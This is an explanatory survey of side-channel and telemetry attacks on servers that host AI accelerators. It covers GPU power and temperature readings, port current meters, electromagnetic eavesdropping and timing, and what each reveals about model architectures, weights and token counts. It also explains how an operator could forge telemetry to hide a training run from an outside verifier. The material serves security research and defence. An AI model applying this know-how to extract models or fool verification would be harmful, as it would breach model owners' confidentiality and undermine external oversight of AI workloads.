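# Side-channel and telemetry attacks on host systems that reach AI accelerators

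## How a host machine powers, drives and watches its AI accelerators

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). It sits inside a server, called the host, that supplies its data, commands and electricity. The host includes ordinary processors and memory, an operating system, drivers, a power supply and some management hardware. Work on the accelerator affects all of them. For example, current rises, fans speed up and some messages take longer to arrive. Security researchers call such an effect a side channel when it unintentionally reveals something about the computation. Hosts also deliberately record their own power, temperature, utilisation and errors, and these readings are called telemetry.

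An attacker can use both kinds of signal to learn what an accelerator is computing, and the same access sometimes lets the attacker disturb the work or falsify the record of it. A verifier, an outside party that wants to check what an operator's accelerators are running, has to rely on much the same signals.

### The path of one request

A question typed to a chatbot reaches the server's network card as an encrypted web request. Software on the host's central processor (CPU) handles the connection and splits the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments on which a language model operates. In *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that tokenization accounted for up to roughly 80% of the delay before the first output token when prompts were long, batches were large and the GPU had already cached most of the conversation.

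A scheduler, also on the CPU, then groups the request with those of other users. The driver, the software through which the operating system controls the GPU, passes along commands to launch kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic. Commands and token numbers cross PCI Express (PCIe), the link that joins plug-in devices to the processor and its memory. *Veiled Pathways*, by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, describes how copy engines on the GPU move data to and from host memory without the CPU handling each transfer. The operator has already loaded the model's weights into the GPU's own memory, before the first request came in.

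After the GPU computes each token, control returns to the host, which checks whether the answer has ended, updates the batch and launches the next round. Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blink* that this happens after every step even with CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that replays a recorded sequence of kernel launches with a single command. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 passes through host software, or fewer if the software handles several tokens at a time. The host converts the tokens to text and the network card sends the text out, often as it is generated. The CPU's load, the traffic on the PCIe link and the packets on the network can therefore all follow the timing of the model's output.

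Some servers depart from this layout. NVIDIA connects the network cards of its DGX B300 server directly to the GPUs. A prototype by Siavashi and colleagues places requests directly into GPU memory and schedules them on the GPU, without involving the host CPU. On some integrated platforms, the CPU and GPU communicate mainly over a chip-to-chip link, so PCIe traffic figures may not represent the real flow, according to Arch Linux's *nvidia-smi* manual page. An attacker who has studied one kind of server can't assume that the same readings mean the same thing on another.

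### The power path and the instruments along it

*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) traces electricity from a utility connection at 13,800 volts through a substation, battery-backed supplies and distribution units to the rack, and then down to about one volt at the processor. For *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), Yang, Adámek and Armour took several GPU cards apart to trace the last part of this path. Most of a plug-in card's power comes from the server's power supply through a 12-volt cable, and the PCIe slot can add up to 75 watts. The current passes through shunt resistors, whose small known resistance lets a monitoring chip calculate the current from the voltage across them. Voltage regulators then convert the supply to the low voltage that the GPU needs.

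Software reads the shunt resistor measurements through NVML, the NVIDIA Management Library. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* lists utilisation, memory, temperature, power, clock speeds and running processes among the things a program can query, and the command-line tool nvidia-smi is built on the same library. Programs can also control the GPU through NVML. Some of its figures are easy to misread. Utilisation, for instance, is the percentage of time during which at least one kernel was running, so a kernel that uses a small part of the chip counts the same as one that fills it.

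Performance counters are hardware registers in both the host's CPU and the GPU that count events such as executed instructions and memory accesses. When Siavashi and colleagues ran a file-compression program beside a language-model server, the CPU's counters showed the miss rate in the shared cache rising from 7% to 71.6%, a fairly clear sign that another program was busy on the same machine. Researchers have also trained statistical models that predict a GPU's power use from its counters, as Yang and colleagues recount, so an attacker who can read the counters could still estimate power use if only the power sensor were blocked.

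The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer that keeps working when the main system is off. NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* describes the one in DGX H100 and H200 servers. It has its own network port and reports on power supplies, voltages, temperatures and fans. It can also cut the power, reset the machine, update firmware or open a remote console. On the newer B300, it can also query the GPUs' power limit and cap power, according to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*. Large racks add more such computers. In the GB300 rack covered by Lenovo's *management options* page, the shelf of power supplies has its own controller, with separate firmware and logs.

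Power limits and temperature sensors affect how fast a GPU runs. If the GPU draws more power than its software limit allows, its clocks slow down. According to the nvidia-smi manual, overheating or a "power brake" signal from the server's power supply can reduce the core clocks by a factor of two or more.

The operator controls all of these instruments, but need not control a meter on the rack's or building's supply cable. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) argue in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that on-chip logs, taps on the links between chips and interviews with staff all require trust in the operator's hardware or people, while an analogue sensor outside the machine does not, provided that someone secures it against tampering. They may be too strict about network taps, since a tap that the verifier owns and guards seems closer to an external sensor than to an on-chip log.

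### Why power and timing follow the work

A digital chip uses most of its varying power when transistors switch. Engineers approximate this dynamic power as

P = aCV²f

where P is the power in watts, a is the activity factor (the fraction of the circuit that switches in a clock cycle), C is the capacitance that the switching has to charge, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Suppose a controller cuts both voltage and frequency by 10%. The voltage term falls to 0.9² = 0.81 of its old value and the frequency term to 0.9, so dynamic power falls to 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%.

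Total power falls by less because transistors also leak current when they aren't switching. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) gives this static power as the leakage current times the voltage. For a chip with 500 watts of dynamic power and 100 watts of static power, the same cut would leave roughly 365 watts of dynamic and 90 watts of static power, about 76% of the original total, if the leakage current stayed the same.

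An attacker is most interested in a, which depends on both the program and the data. The program matters because a large matrix multiplication keeps far more of the chip switching than waiting for data does. The data matters because a four-bit register switches four bits when it goes from 0000 to 1111, but only one when it goes from 0000 to 0001. That difference is tiny compared with the power draw of a whole GPU, but researchers have recovered parts of models from it with fine enough measurements and many repetitions.

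Voltage and frequency also change with the workload, since GPUs lower their clocks when idle. Miao and colleagues monitored the memory clock of an NVIDIA RTX 3080, a desktop card. The clock idles at 405 MHz, but launching an empty kernel raised it, and a second program could read the change without a power sensor.

A program takes longer to run when it has more arithmetic to do or more data to move. Two programs that compete for the same cache or link also slow each other down, so one program's speed is a rough measure of the other's activity.

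### The phases of training and inference

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for a batch of examples. The backward pass then calculates the gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would alter the error. If many GPUs share the job, they exchange gradients so that they all hold the same average. Finally, the optimiser update adjusts the weights.

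The forward and backward passes keep the chip busy, while the exchange leaves much of it waiting. Compute-heavy phases typically take 55% to 80% of the cycle, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). A more detailed model in *On the Stability of Power Systems with AI Data Centers* (2026) assigns separate power levels to the forward pass, the backward pass, the recomputation of intermediate results and idling, with the forward pass highest. Neither paper assigns a separate level to the optimiser update.

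The depth of the dip is less settled. Jensen and colleagues put it at about 80% within milliseconds for an NVIDIA H100, and estimate that the power draw of a job on 50,000 GPUs might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. In their simulation, Kimpson and colleagues assume an average dip of 30% of the workload's peak power. Both figures could be right for different jobs, since software can overlap communication with computation. The length of the cycle also varies. Kimpson and colleagues assume 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second, while the largest dips in the power trace that Jensen and colleagues used as a test came about 22 seconds apart.

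Inference, the use of a finished model, has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass of heavy parallel arithmetic. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, using stored results from earlier steps. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) divides the energy into a fixed amount that includes prefill and a further amount for each decode step. With a small Llama model on an H200 GPU and 16 requests at once, the paper reports 1.19 kilojoules for answers of 10 tokens and 5.93 kilojoules for answers of 512. Fitting its formula to those two figures gives a fixed 1.1 kilojoules plus about 9.4 joules per decode step for the whole batch. Anyone who knew the model, the batch and the prompt length could presumably estimate the length of the answers from the energy.

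Decode has its own periodic pattern, but a busy server keeps adding and dropping requests, so Kimpson and colleagues model its power draw as broad fluctuations with no regular period. Their simulation assumes this difference from training, which is reasonable given how serving software schedules requests.

### What a slow reading can show

How much of this a sensor can pick up depends first on its sampling rate, the number of readings it takes per second. A sensor that takes seven readings a second takes one about every 143 milliseconds. In a one-second training step, about four to six of the seven readings fall in the compute phase and the rest in the exchange, so the alternation is visible. A single network layer that takes one millisecond is not visible, because about 143 such layers could run between readings. In general, detecting a regular pattern takes more than two readings per cycle,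 so this sensor can only detect patterns that repeat fewer than 3.5 times a second.

The averaging window matters just as much. Vellaisamy and colleagues note that the H100's standard power figure in NVML is an average over one second. A program could query it seven times a second and still see an almost flat line during training with a one-second cycle, because every average would cover one full cycle. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), NVIDIA's drivers since 2023 also offer an "instant" reading, but it updates only about ten times a second.

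Yang and colleagues tested over 70 GPUs by running a load that switched between high and low power at a controlled rate. For some of the GPUs, they also compared the reported power with readings from an external meter, taken 5,000 times a second. On the A100 and H100, the instant power reading covered only 25 milliseconds out of every 100, so nvidia-smi could report anything from 80 to 200 watts for the same kernel. They tested no GPUs newer than the H100's generation and no drivers later than 2023, so newer GPUs may behave differently.

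Fast patterns can also appear in the readings as slow ones that aren't real. When the test load's period was very close to the A100's 100-millisecond update interval, the reported power drifted slowly up and down even though the load itself was steady. Running a program repeatedly partly overcomes the sensor's limited sampling. Yang and colleagues inserted short delays between runs of the same program so that the sensor's window covered different parts of it, which cut the spread of their energy errors from as much as 30% to under 5%. A low sampling rate protects a single brief event much better than one that recurs thousands of times, as operations in neural networks often do.

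NVML's energy counter keeps a running total, so it includes the energy used in short bursts but doesn't record their order or shape.

### Who attacks, and what they can do

Attacks on the host can cause three kinds of harm. They can expose secrets, including a model's architecture and weights and users' inputs. They can disrupt computation, causing slow service, crashes or wrong results. They can also falsify records so that they no longer match what the accelerator did, whether or not anything else went wrong.

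*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) sorts attackers by whether they only observe or also interfere, and by whether they have physical access. For a server, it helps to be more specific about the attacker's position. A co-tenant is another customer or program on the same machine or accelerator. An ordinary program on the host has a user account but no special rights. A privileged operator controls the operating system, the drivers and the BMC. A network observer sees traffic to and from the server, and a physical attacker can get close to the hardware.

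| Attacker | Exposed secrets | Disrupted computation | Falsified records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant | Plausible, through shared parts | Plausible, by overloading them | Unlikely; can add noise to readings |
| Ordinary program on the host | Plausible, through open telemetry | Plausible, as for a co-tenant | Unlikely without a software flaw |
| Privileged operator | Plausible, often without any side channel | Easy | Plausible for any reading that passes through its software |
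| Network observer | Plausible, from message sizes and timing | Only if able to delay or block traffic | Only if monitoring traffic is unprotected |
| Person near the machine | Plausible, with a probe | Easy, through power or cooling | Plausible, by altering a sensor |

The first two rows overlap and differ mostly in access to telemetry. A co-tenant inside a well-configured virtual machine may get no readings of the whole GPU and has to infer activity from delays. A program on the host itself can often read telemetry directly. Yang and colleagues note that NVIDIA's power readings need no administrator rights, and Miao and colleagues read clocks and the utilisation of the video engines from an ordinary account. Either attacker can also do damage just by running a heavy CPU load. In tests by Siavashi and colleagues, three widely used serving systems kept only 28% to 54% of their throughput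 when they shared the host with CPU-heavy programs that were not designed to cause harm.

Someone with physical access to a card can corrupt its power readings at the sensor. Yang and colleagues mention that overclocking enthusiasts short-circuit the shunt resistors on their cards so the cards draw more power than their limit should permit. The sensor then reads too low, and the software reports the wrong figure unchanged.

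The operator's place in the table depends on whose work is running. A cloud customer may fear that the operator will copy a model or read the prompts. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by encrypting the workload and isolating it from the host's operator. When the operator runs its own work, it has no secret to steal, and the party at risk is the verifier. An operator that wants to hide a training run could forge readings without breaking into anything, because it already administers the driver, the BMC and the logs.

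## What power, heat and electromagnetic signals reveal about a model

A program running under an ordinary user account can often read a GPU's power draw and temperature. Someone near the machine can pick up related signals from the current in a USB port or from the radio waves the card gives off. Researchers have used these signals to identify neural networks, list their layers and, on a small embedded computer, recover some of their weights.

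### From a trace to a substitute model

Most of these attacks follow the same steps. The attacker runs many known models on a GPU like the victim's and records a trace for each, which is a series of readings of one signal over time. Software reduces each trace to features, such as its average level, how fast it climbs and how often it repeats. The attacker then trains a classifier, a program that sorts examples into labelled groups, to match these features to models. Finally, the attacker records the victim's trace and uses the classifier to find the known model that matches it best.

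A correct match reveals the model's architecture, meaning the number, kinds and sizes of its layers, but not its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The attacker can then train a substitute with the same architecture. The substitute may be useful as a copy, and it can also help the attacker prepare adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model answer wrongly. An example that fools one network often fools another of similar design, so the attacker can refine it on the substitute and then try it on the real system.

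A classifier of this kind can only choose among the architectures it was trained on, so it will misidentify a new architecture as one of those. To recover an unfamiliar architecture, an attacker has to identify the trace piece by piece, which requires a much more detailed signal.

### Power and temperature readings from software

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used only the power and temperature figures that nvidia-smi shows to any user. They studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer for translation has an encoder, which processes the whole input sentence at once, and a decoder, which produces the translation word by word. Both are stacks of layers, each with several attention heads, which compute how the words relate to one another.

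On a laptop GPU, a small translation model drew about 6 watts while the encoder ran. Power then rose in steps to about 20 watts as the decoder processed a lengthening sentence. Models with more layers produced more steps. A convolutional neural network (CNN), a type common in image recognition, drew a steady 27.5 watts or so.

The team had hoped to take 10 or 100 readings a second, but each inference ended too quickly to show a pattern, so it settled on seven, the slowest rate available. This explanation is hard to follow, since reading a sensor more slowly doesn't make an inference last longer. Running each model continuously for 120 seconds on the server GPU used for the main experiments probably helped more.

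That GPU was an NVIDIA A40. At seven readings a second, a 120-second trace holds about 840 readings. The researchers recorded 100 traces per model, used 80 to train a small neural network as a classifier and 20 to test it, and repeated this over five splits of the data. On average, the classifier identified the right family for 89% of traces from eight public language models and 84.75% of traces from eight vision models. In the best splits, these figures were 95% and 91.25%, but the averages are a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

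These results are still far better than guessing. Four of the eight language models belonged to the T5 family, so a program that always answered "T5" would have been right half the time.

*Energon* also reports 100% accuracy for the number of layers or attention heads within a family. In Meta's family, the classifier had only two models to distinguish, one with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers and one with 24 of each. In the T5 family, it chose among four models, each with a different number of heads. The classifier identified a known model, which has a known count, rather than counting layers in the trace. On nine transformers that the team built itself, accuracy was 100% except among the four models with 16 heads, where it was 96.25%.

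Every model in these tests was also in the classifier's training data. Chaudhuri and colleagues did this deliberately, arguing that the most-downloaded transformers share a small set of layouts. That argument is fair for a company that serves a popular public model, perhaps retrained on its own data, but it doesn't apply to a laboratory with its own architecture. The experiments didn't measure how often the classifier would confidently misidentify that laboratory's model.

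The paper's threat model puts the victim and the attacker in separate virtual machines on one physical GPU. It argues that the power and temperature sensors measure the whole chip, so a provider can't separate the readings by customer. But the paper describes no run in which a program in one virtual machine recorded a victim in another, so the cross-machine attack is an assumption. The nearest experiments ran other jobs on the GPU alongside the transformer, which tests the effect of noise rather than the isolation between virtual machines. The experiments do show what a program can learn once it has the readings for the whole card. Whether another customer on the same GPU can get those readings depends on how the provider partitions the GPU and what telemetry it leaves on.

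Temperature is also less useful than the results may suggest. The researchers let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording, and its temperature then rose in small steps, faster for larger models. They argue that a real attacker could skip the cooling because a server runs the same model continuously. But the temperature of a continuously running GPU has probably levelled off, so the attacker could not measure the rate of rise, which was the informative part.

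To show how useful the leak is, the team built a substitute for a public German-to-English translation model, using the correct counts of six layers and eight heads. The substitute's translations scored about 93 to 93.5 out of 100 on a measure that compares the meaning of two texts. An attacker might not know the width of one part of each layer, so the researchers varied it fourfold, and the score changed by less than half a point. They report no substitute with the wrong number of layers, so it is unclear how much the leaked counts contributed. A second experiment used substitutes to prepare adversarial images against two of Google's vision models, with success rates between 83% and 99%, but it also lacked a comparison with a badly matched substitute.

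The team told NVIDIA about its findings before publishing. The researchers report that NVIDIA said operators should disable telemetry for security-sensitive uses such as confidential computing and partitioned GPUs, and that it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. NVIDIA also offered to credit them on its security page and agreed to publication. In effect, NVIDIA accepted that the readings leak information and left it to operators to turn them off.

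### The performance counters that leaked earlier

NVIDIA had received a similar report seven years earlier. *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) describes a spy program that shared a GPU with a neural network and read the GPU's performance counters. Because the two programs competed for the same hardware, the counts changed with the network's activity. A classifier trained on these counts could recover details as specific as the number of neurons in a layer, according to UC Riverside (2018), where the team worked. The researchers suggested limiting how often a program could read the counters or making the counts less precise.

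NVIDIA chose a different fix, telling the team that it intended to publish a patch that would let administrators block ordinary user accounts from accessing the counters. In 2025, Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that newer GPUs often disable the counters or reserve them for administrators, and that attacks built on them were becoming less practical.

That history was part of their reason for turning to power and temperature readings, which were still accessible. So far, attackers who lose one source of readings have moved to another. The counters reveal more than power readings because they count particular kinds of events, while a power reading is a single total. But operators have a stronger reason to leave power and temperature readings on, because monitoring tools need them to keep a GPU healthy.

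### A current meter in a USB or HDMI port

Turning off telemetry does not stop an attacker from measuring electrical current directly. In *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights*, Arefin and Serwadda (2024) built a small device that plugs into a port on a desktop computer and measures the current there. The port and the GPU share a power supply, so when the GPU suddenly needs more power, the current at the port fluctuates until the supply steadies. The device took 40,000 readings a second. Because it used no data connection to the computer, nothing prompted the operating system to raise an alert.

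The test machine had a single NVIDIA RTX 2060 Super, a consumer card, and ran CNNs from ten families. A classifier identified the correct family for 94.25% of traces from the HDMI port when the CNNs were classifying a random set of images, and for 87.36% when the images were all cats and dogs. For traces from the USB port, the figures were 56.77% and 71.35%, respectively. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

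When Arefin and Serwadda added traces from unknown models and let the classifier answer "unknown", accuracy at the USB port rose from 56.77% to 98.85%. They don't explain the increase, which is surprising because an extra option normally makes classification harder. The HDMI results hardly changed and seem a safer basis for judging the method.

They also tested whether the classifier could identify the family of a new model variant when the attacker had traces from only one other variant in each family. Accuracy was 68% to 76% across the two ports. This is evidence that families share a recognisable pattern, but an attacker would be wrong about a quarter to a third of the time, and a correct answer would not identify the exact model.

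The attacker must be able to reach the back of the computer. The researchers avoided running browsers, games or other extra software during their recordings, and they expect a second heavy job to weaken the results. They are also unsure why the signal gets through. Worn power supplies may be the cause, or even new ones may not smooth out changes this small. The second explanation would make the leak much more general. Testing servers, which have larger and often duplicated power supplies, would help to decide between the two explanations.

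### Reading the layers through a wall

ModelSpy, the attack that Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, needs no contact with the machine. Several parts of a GPU, including its memory clock and voltage regulators, continuously give off radio waves. As a neural network reads and writes memory, the strength of these waves changes, much as the strength of an AM radio signal follows a voice. The paper simplifies this to

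s_EM(t) = s_carrier(t) × s_DNN(t)

where s_EM is the signal that reaches the antenna at time t, s_carrier is the wave that the GPU gives off anyway, and s_DNN is the pattern of memory activity that the network causes. The attacker wants the last term. A layer that moves a lot of data looks different from one that moves little, so the pattern changes where one layer ends and the next begins.

Xiao and colleagues trained a neural network to label each moment of the signal with the type of layer then running. It uses the rest of the trace as context, because a single instant could belong to many kinds of layer. It then estimates each layer's settings, such as filter size. Matching whole traces to known models wouldn't work for new architectures, because there are too many possibilities. With only five types of layer, a 100-layer network has 5¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or about 10⁷⁰.

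Training a network like this takes many precisely labeled recordings, and matching an antenna's recording to what the GPU was doing is laborious. NVIDIA's profiling software, which the attacker needs only on their own machine and not on the victim's, can log memory traffic 10,000 times a second along with the layer responsible. The logged traffic rises and falls with the radio signal, so the researchers first trained the network on memory logs from 2,300 architectures and then adjusted it with radio recordings of another 260. This raised accuracy from 92.5%, with radio recordings alone, to 97.6%.

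The tests used 260 further architectures that the network had not been trained on, running on five consumer cards from NVIDIA's RTX 30 and 40 series. A radio receiver took 8 million readings a second, which software cleaned and reduced to 10,000 a second. With the antenna one metre away and no wall in between, ModelSpy labelled 97.6% of moments correctly and got 94.0% of the layer settings right. The researchers then tested one of the cards with the antenna behind different walls. Labelling accuracy was 97.1% with a clear line of sight and about 96% through wood, concrete or glass. Concrete reduced accuracy on the layer settings the most, from 88.4% to 85.7%.

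These percentages count moments, so a layer that runs longer carries more weight. The researchers also counted how many layers someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the recovered list. The average was 14 corrections per 100 layers, with about 5 for variants of AlexNet, a small image network, and 20 for ResNet-101, a much deeper one. An attacker therefore gets a good approximation of the architecture, though one with many errors for deep networks. These errors may not matter much, because when the researchers trained four of the recovered networks on a standard image task, each came within about one percentage point of the original's accuracy.

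Xiao and colleagues also ran the comparison that *Energon* lacks, testing adversarial images prepared on substitutes with various architectures against five victim models. Images from substitutes that followed ModelSpy's recovered architecture succeeded more often than those from a combination of common architectures, by about 20 percentage points on average. The success rate rose from 24% to 59% against a vision transformer, but only from 41% to 56% against ResNet-101. A plain ResNet-34 substitute also reached 56% against ResNet-101, so knowing the model family was enough for that victim.

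The signal weakens with distance. Accuracy on one card was 86.7% at five metres but only 42.3% at seven. Accuracy also falls when the attacker's practice machine differs from the victim's in hardware or software. When the attacker trained on one card and attacked another of the same generation, average accuracy was roughly 85% to 92%, and across generations it was 70.5%. A network trained on recordings of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, labelled only 66.9% of moments correctly when the victim used TensorFlow, a rival library. Training on both brought this back to 95%. Layers with unusual settings missing from the training data remain hard to identify.

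Popular Science, in its account of the attack, points out that ModelSpy can't reach the weights, the training data or the source code.

### Recovering weights

Weights are much harder to read than layers because changing one weight alters the power draw only slightly. Attackers overcome this with correlation power analysis, a technique from code-breaking that requires them to know the inputs. For each possible value of a weight, they calculate how many bits in a register would switch as the chip multiplies that value by each input. They then compare these predictions with the recorded traces, and the value whose predictions follow the traces most closely is the most likely.

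Suppose the attacker is deciding whether a weight is 2 or 3. The inputs are 5 and then 3, and the register is reset to 0000 before each one. A weight of 3 gives 15 (1111) and 9 (1001), so four bits switch for the first input and two for the second. A weight of 2 gives 10 (1010) and 6 (0110), so two bits switch each time. If the signal is stronger for the first input than for the second, 3 is the better guess. Noise hides the difference in any single comparison, so the attacker repeats it many thousands of times.

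*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Tensor Cores, the parts of an NVIDIA GPU that specialise in multiplying matrices. Earlier work had attacked only the GPU's general-purpose cores, but most large models run on Tensor Cores. The researchers targeted a two-layer CNN running on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and cameras with a GPU built into its main chip. They held a probe just above the bare silicon and took 20 billion readings a second.

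A GPU does many multiplications at once, which would normally bury the one of interest. Horvath and colleagues turned this to their advantage. The GPU runs its threads, or streams of instructions, in groups of 32 called warps. In the instruction they attacked, a warp multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at the same moment. Their model therefore predicts the sum

P = HD₁ + HD₂ + … + HD₁₆

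where P is the predicted power and each HD is the number of bits that switch in one of the 16 results. Since a correct guess is correct for all 16, the sum gives a clearer match than one thread alone. The same weight also turns up again later in the calculation, and the researchers could combine those moments too.

The attack recovered all 288 weights of the first layer. The paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another, while the previous attack needed millions. For one weight, combining three moments reduced the number to about 10,000.

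The result depends on conditions that few attackers would have. The Jetson's chip has no metal lid, so the probe could sit directly above the circuits. The attackers also chose the network's inputs. Each computed value depended on four weights, and they set three of the four inputs to zero so that only one weight affected it. Without that control, they would have to guess four 8-bit weights together, or about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. They attacked only the first layer, where an outsider has the most control over the inputs.

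*Kraken* also tests the idea from a distance on a larger system, an RTX 4090 (a high-end consumer card) running the small language model Llama 3.2 1B. An antenna stood one metre away behind glass. The researchers assumed that they already knew seven of the eight weights that affect a result, which left 5,106 plausible values for the eighth. They tried to recover one weight in each of three matrices, using 2 million traces. The correct value ranked first for one weight and close to the top for the other two.

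That is clear evidence that information about the weights reaches the antenna, but it doesn't let an attacker steal a model. Horvath and colleagues call the distant attack "not yet practical". A language model converts each word into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication, so the attacker can choose the words but can't set the numbers to zero one at a time, the technique that made the Jetson attack manageable.

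An attacker may not need to steal a whole model. Many companies adapt a public model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest unchanged. An attacker who recognised the public model would need only the additional weights. *Kraken* recovered 288 weights, though, and a LoRA adaptation can add millions.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Access needed | Readings per second | What it recovered |
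|---|---|---|---|
| Software telemetry (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | A user account that can read the GPU's power and temperature | 7 | The family of a known model, and which member of it |
| Port meter (Arefin and Serwadda) | A few moments at the back of the computer | 40,000 | The family of a CNN |
| ModelSpy (Xiao and colleagues) | A position within about six metres | 8 million, reduced to 10,000 | The order, types and settings of layers |
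| Close probe (Horvath and colleagues) | Bare silicon, and control of the inputs | 20 billion | The 288 weights of one layer |
| Distant antenna (Horvath and colleagues) | A position about one metre away, and known inputs | 4 million | The number of output tokens, and partial information about single weights |

More frequent sampling generally reveals finer detail. ModelSpy's recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average and, after reduction to 10,000 readings a second, contained about 1,200 readings, enough to mark where layers begin and end. *Energon* took seven readings a second, so it would get at most one from a network that finished in the same time. It could measure only the network's average effect on power and temperature over many runs, which is enough to tell a large model from a small one.

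An attacker gains more from a sensor close to the source than from a faster one at the end of a long path. The port meter took four times as many readings a second as ModelSpy finally used, but it yielded much less information because the power supply smooths away most of the GPU's activity before it reaches a USB port.

None of these attacks recovered what a user had typed or uploaded. Horvath and colleagues compared recordings of the RTX 4090's signal for a fixed input with recordings for random inputs and found a clear statistical difference. The signal therefore leaks something about the input, but the test doesn't show how to reconstruct it. Mohammadi and colleagues list several studies that reconstructed input images from the power use of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the owner can rewire and which some companies use as accelerators. One of these attacks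 worked remotely on FPGAs in a cloud. The FPGA results are weak evidence about GPUs, because an FPGA design may process an image a few pixels at a time in a regular order, while a GPU works on thousands of values at once.

The number of tokens in an answer leaks more easily. In the recordings of Llama, each token appeared as a separate burst, so an observer could count the tokens by eye.

### Noise, batches and many GPUs

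In laboratory experiments, the attacker usually targets one model on one GPU. A commercial server runs other software, groups requests from many users into batches and often spreads a model over several GPUs.

Extra jobs on the same GPU reduced *Energon*'s accuracy surprisingly little. With a matrix multiplication running alongside, the average accuracy for identifying language model families was 89.25%, about the same as without it. Accuracy in telling members of a family apart fell more, from 100% to 92% for Meta's models and 87% for T5. Running three or four jobs at once caused only a small further drop. However, these loads were steady and repetitive, and they may obscure the model's signal less than a real customer's jobs, which start and stop.

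Radio noise has a clearer effect on ModelSpy. A busy Wi-Fi access point one metre from the victim cut layer accuracy from 97.1% to 88.4%, but at two metres it made almost no difference. Xiao and colleagues suggest running dummy networks on the same GPU as a defence, which implies they expect a second model to confuse the attack more than Wi-Fi does. Horvath and colleagues say metal shielding would stop all leakage at a distance, but not leakage to a probe inside the case.

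ModelSpy worked on batches of 64 to 784 items without being given the batch size. All the items in such a batch start and finish together, whereas a busy language-model server keeps adding and removing requests, and nobody has tested ModelSpy under those conditions. An attacker using the method in *Energon* might confuse a model's size with its load, because a small model with many requests may draw as much power as a large one with few. The experiments ran every model at a steady pace. An attacker would probably need traces of each candidate model under several loads.

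The recordings made at a distance in *Kraken* grew longer as the batch grew, though not in proportion, so an observer who knew the model could roughly estimate the batch size. The tests for leakage filled each batch of 32 or 128 with copies of a single input, which is the best case for the attacker because every copy adds to the same signal. In a real batch, the prompts come from different users, and an attacker would know at most their own.

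All of these experiments measured a single GPU running a whole model. When an operator divides a model among eight GPUs, each runs only some of the layers or a slice of every layer. Software telemetry gives a separate reading for each GPU, so *Energon*'s method might still work with a classifier trained on divided models. A meter on a shared power supply would measure only the combined power draw of all eight. Xiao and colleagues propose using several antennas to separate the GPUs' electromagnetic signals, but leave testing this to future work. Separating them would be hard in a data centre, where identical GPUs sit centimetres apart in metal racks and emit signals at nearly the same frequencies. A probe placed close to a chip would pick up the least interference from neighbouring GPUs, but the attacker would need one on every chip that holds part of the model.

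## What timing on shared hardware and networks reveals

An attacker who can't read a power sensor can still learn about other programs from timing, because programs that share hardware slow each other down. Most of these attacks need no special privileges on the machine.

Suppose copying a small block of data from the host to a GPU takes 10 microseconds when the link is free and 20 when another program is copying too. An attacker times six copies and gets 10, 10, 20, 20, 10 and 20 microseconds. The other program was therefore using the link during the third, fourth and sixth copies. The attacker learns only when the data moved, not what it contained. But a neural network does its work in much the same order every time, so the attacker can identify the network from this pattern, using the same kind of classifier that attackers train on power traces.

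Real measurements also vary at random. If single measurements have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent measurements has a standard deviation of

σ / √n

so patience can make up for noise, but only slowly. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *GATEBLEED*, measured a spread of about 30,000 processor cycles in the response times of a server one network hop away. A delay of 20,000 cycles is easy to miss in a single response, but averaging 1,000 responses cuts the spread to about 950 cycles, and the delay then stands out. For a delay of 150 cycles, an attacker would need about 360,000 responses to bring the spread down to a third of the delay. The size of the delay therefore largely decides whether an attack works from a distance.

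### An accelerator inside the host processor

Each core in recent Intel Xeon server processors has a small accelerator for multiplying matrices, called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). To save electricity, the core powers AMX down in stages when no program uses it. A multiplication takes about 50 cycles if AMX has just been in use. After a long enough pause, it takes about 20,000 cycles, or roughly 10 microseconds, because AMX must power back up first. From the three intermediate stages, it takes about 600, 6,000 and 9,000 cycles.

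Intel had not documented this behaviour, so Kalyanapu and colleagues had to rule out other explanations. The stages remained when the researchers fixed the processor's clock speed, turned off its ordinary sleep states or changed the numbers being multiplied. The processor's power draw also fell in steps, from 142.1 to 138.5 watts, as the pauses grew longer.

The attacker's program has to share a core with the model, so that the operating system switches between them. The attacker sends the model a query and, without needing to see the answer, times one AMX multiplication of its own. A fast multiplication means the model was using AMX a moment earlier, and a slow one means it had stopped.

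Timing can hint at what was in a model's training data if the model does more work on some inputs than on others. An early-exit network computes a confidence score partway through and stops if the score is high enough. Scores tend to be higher for examples the network was trained on, so an early exit hints that the input was in the training data. Determining whether an input was in the training data is called membership inference, and it could show, for instance, that a company trained a model on someone's medical scan or on a copyrighted book.

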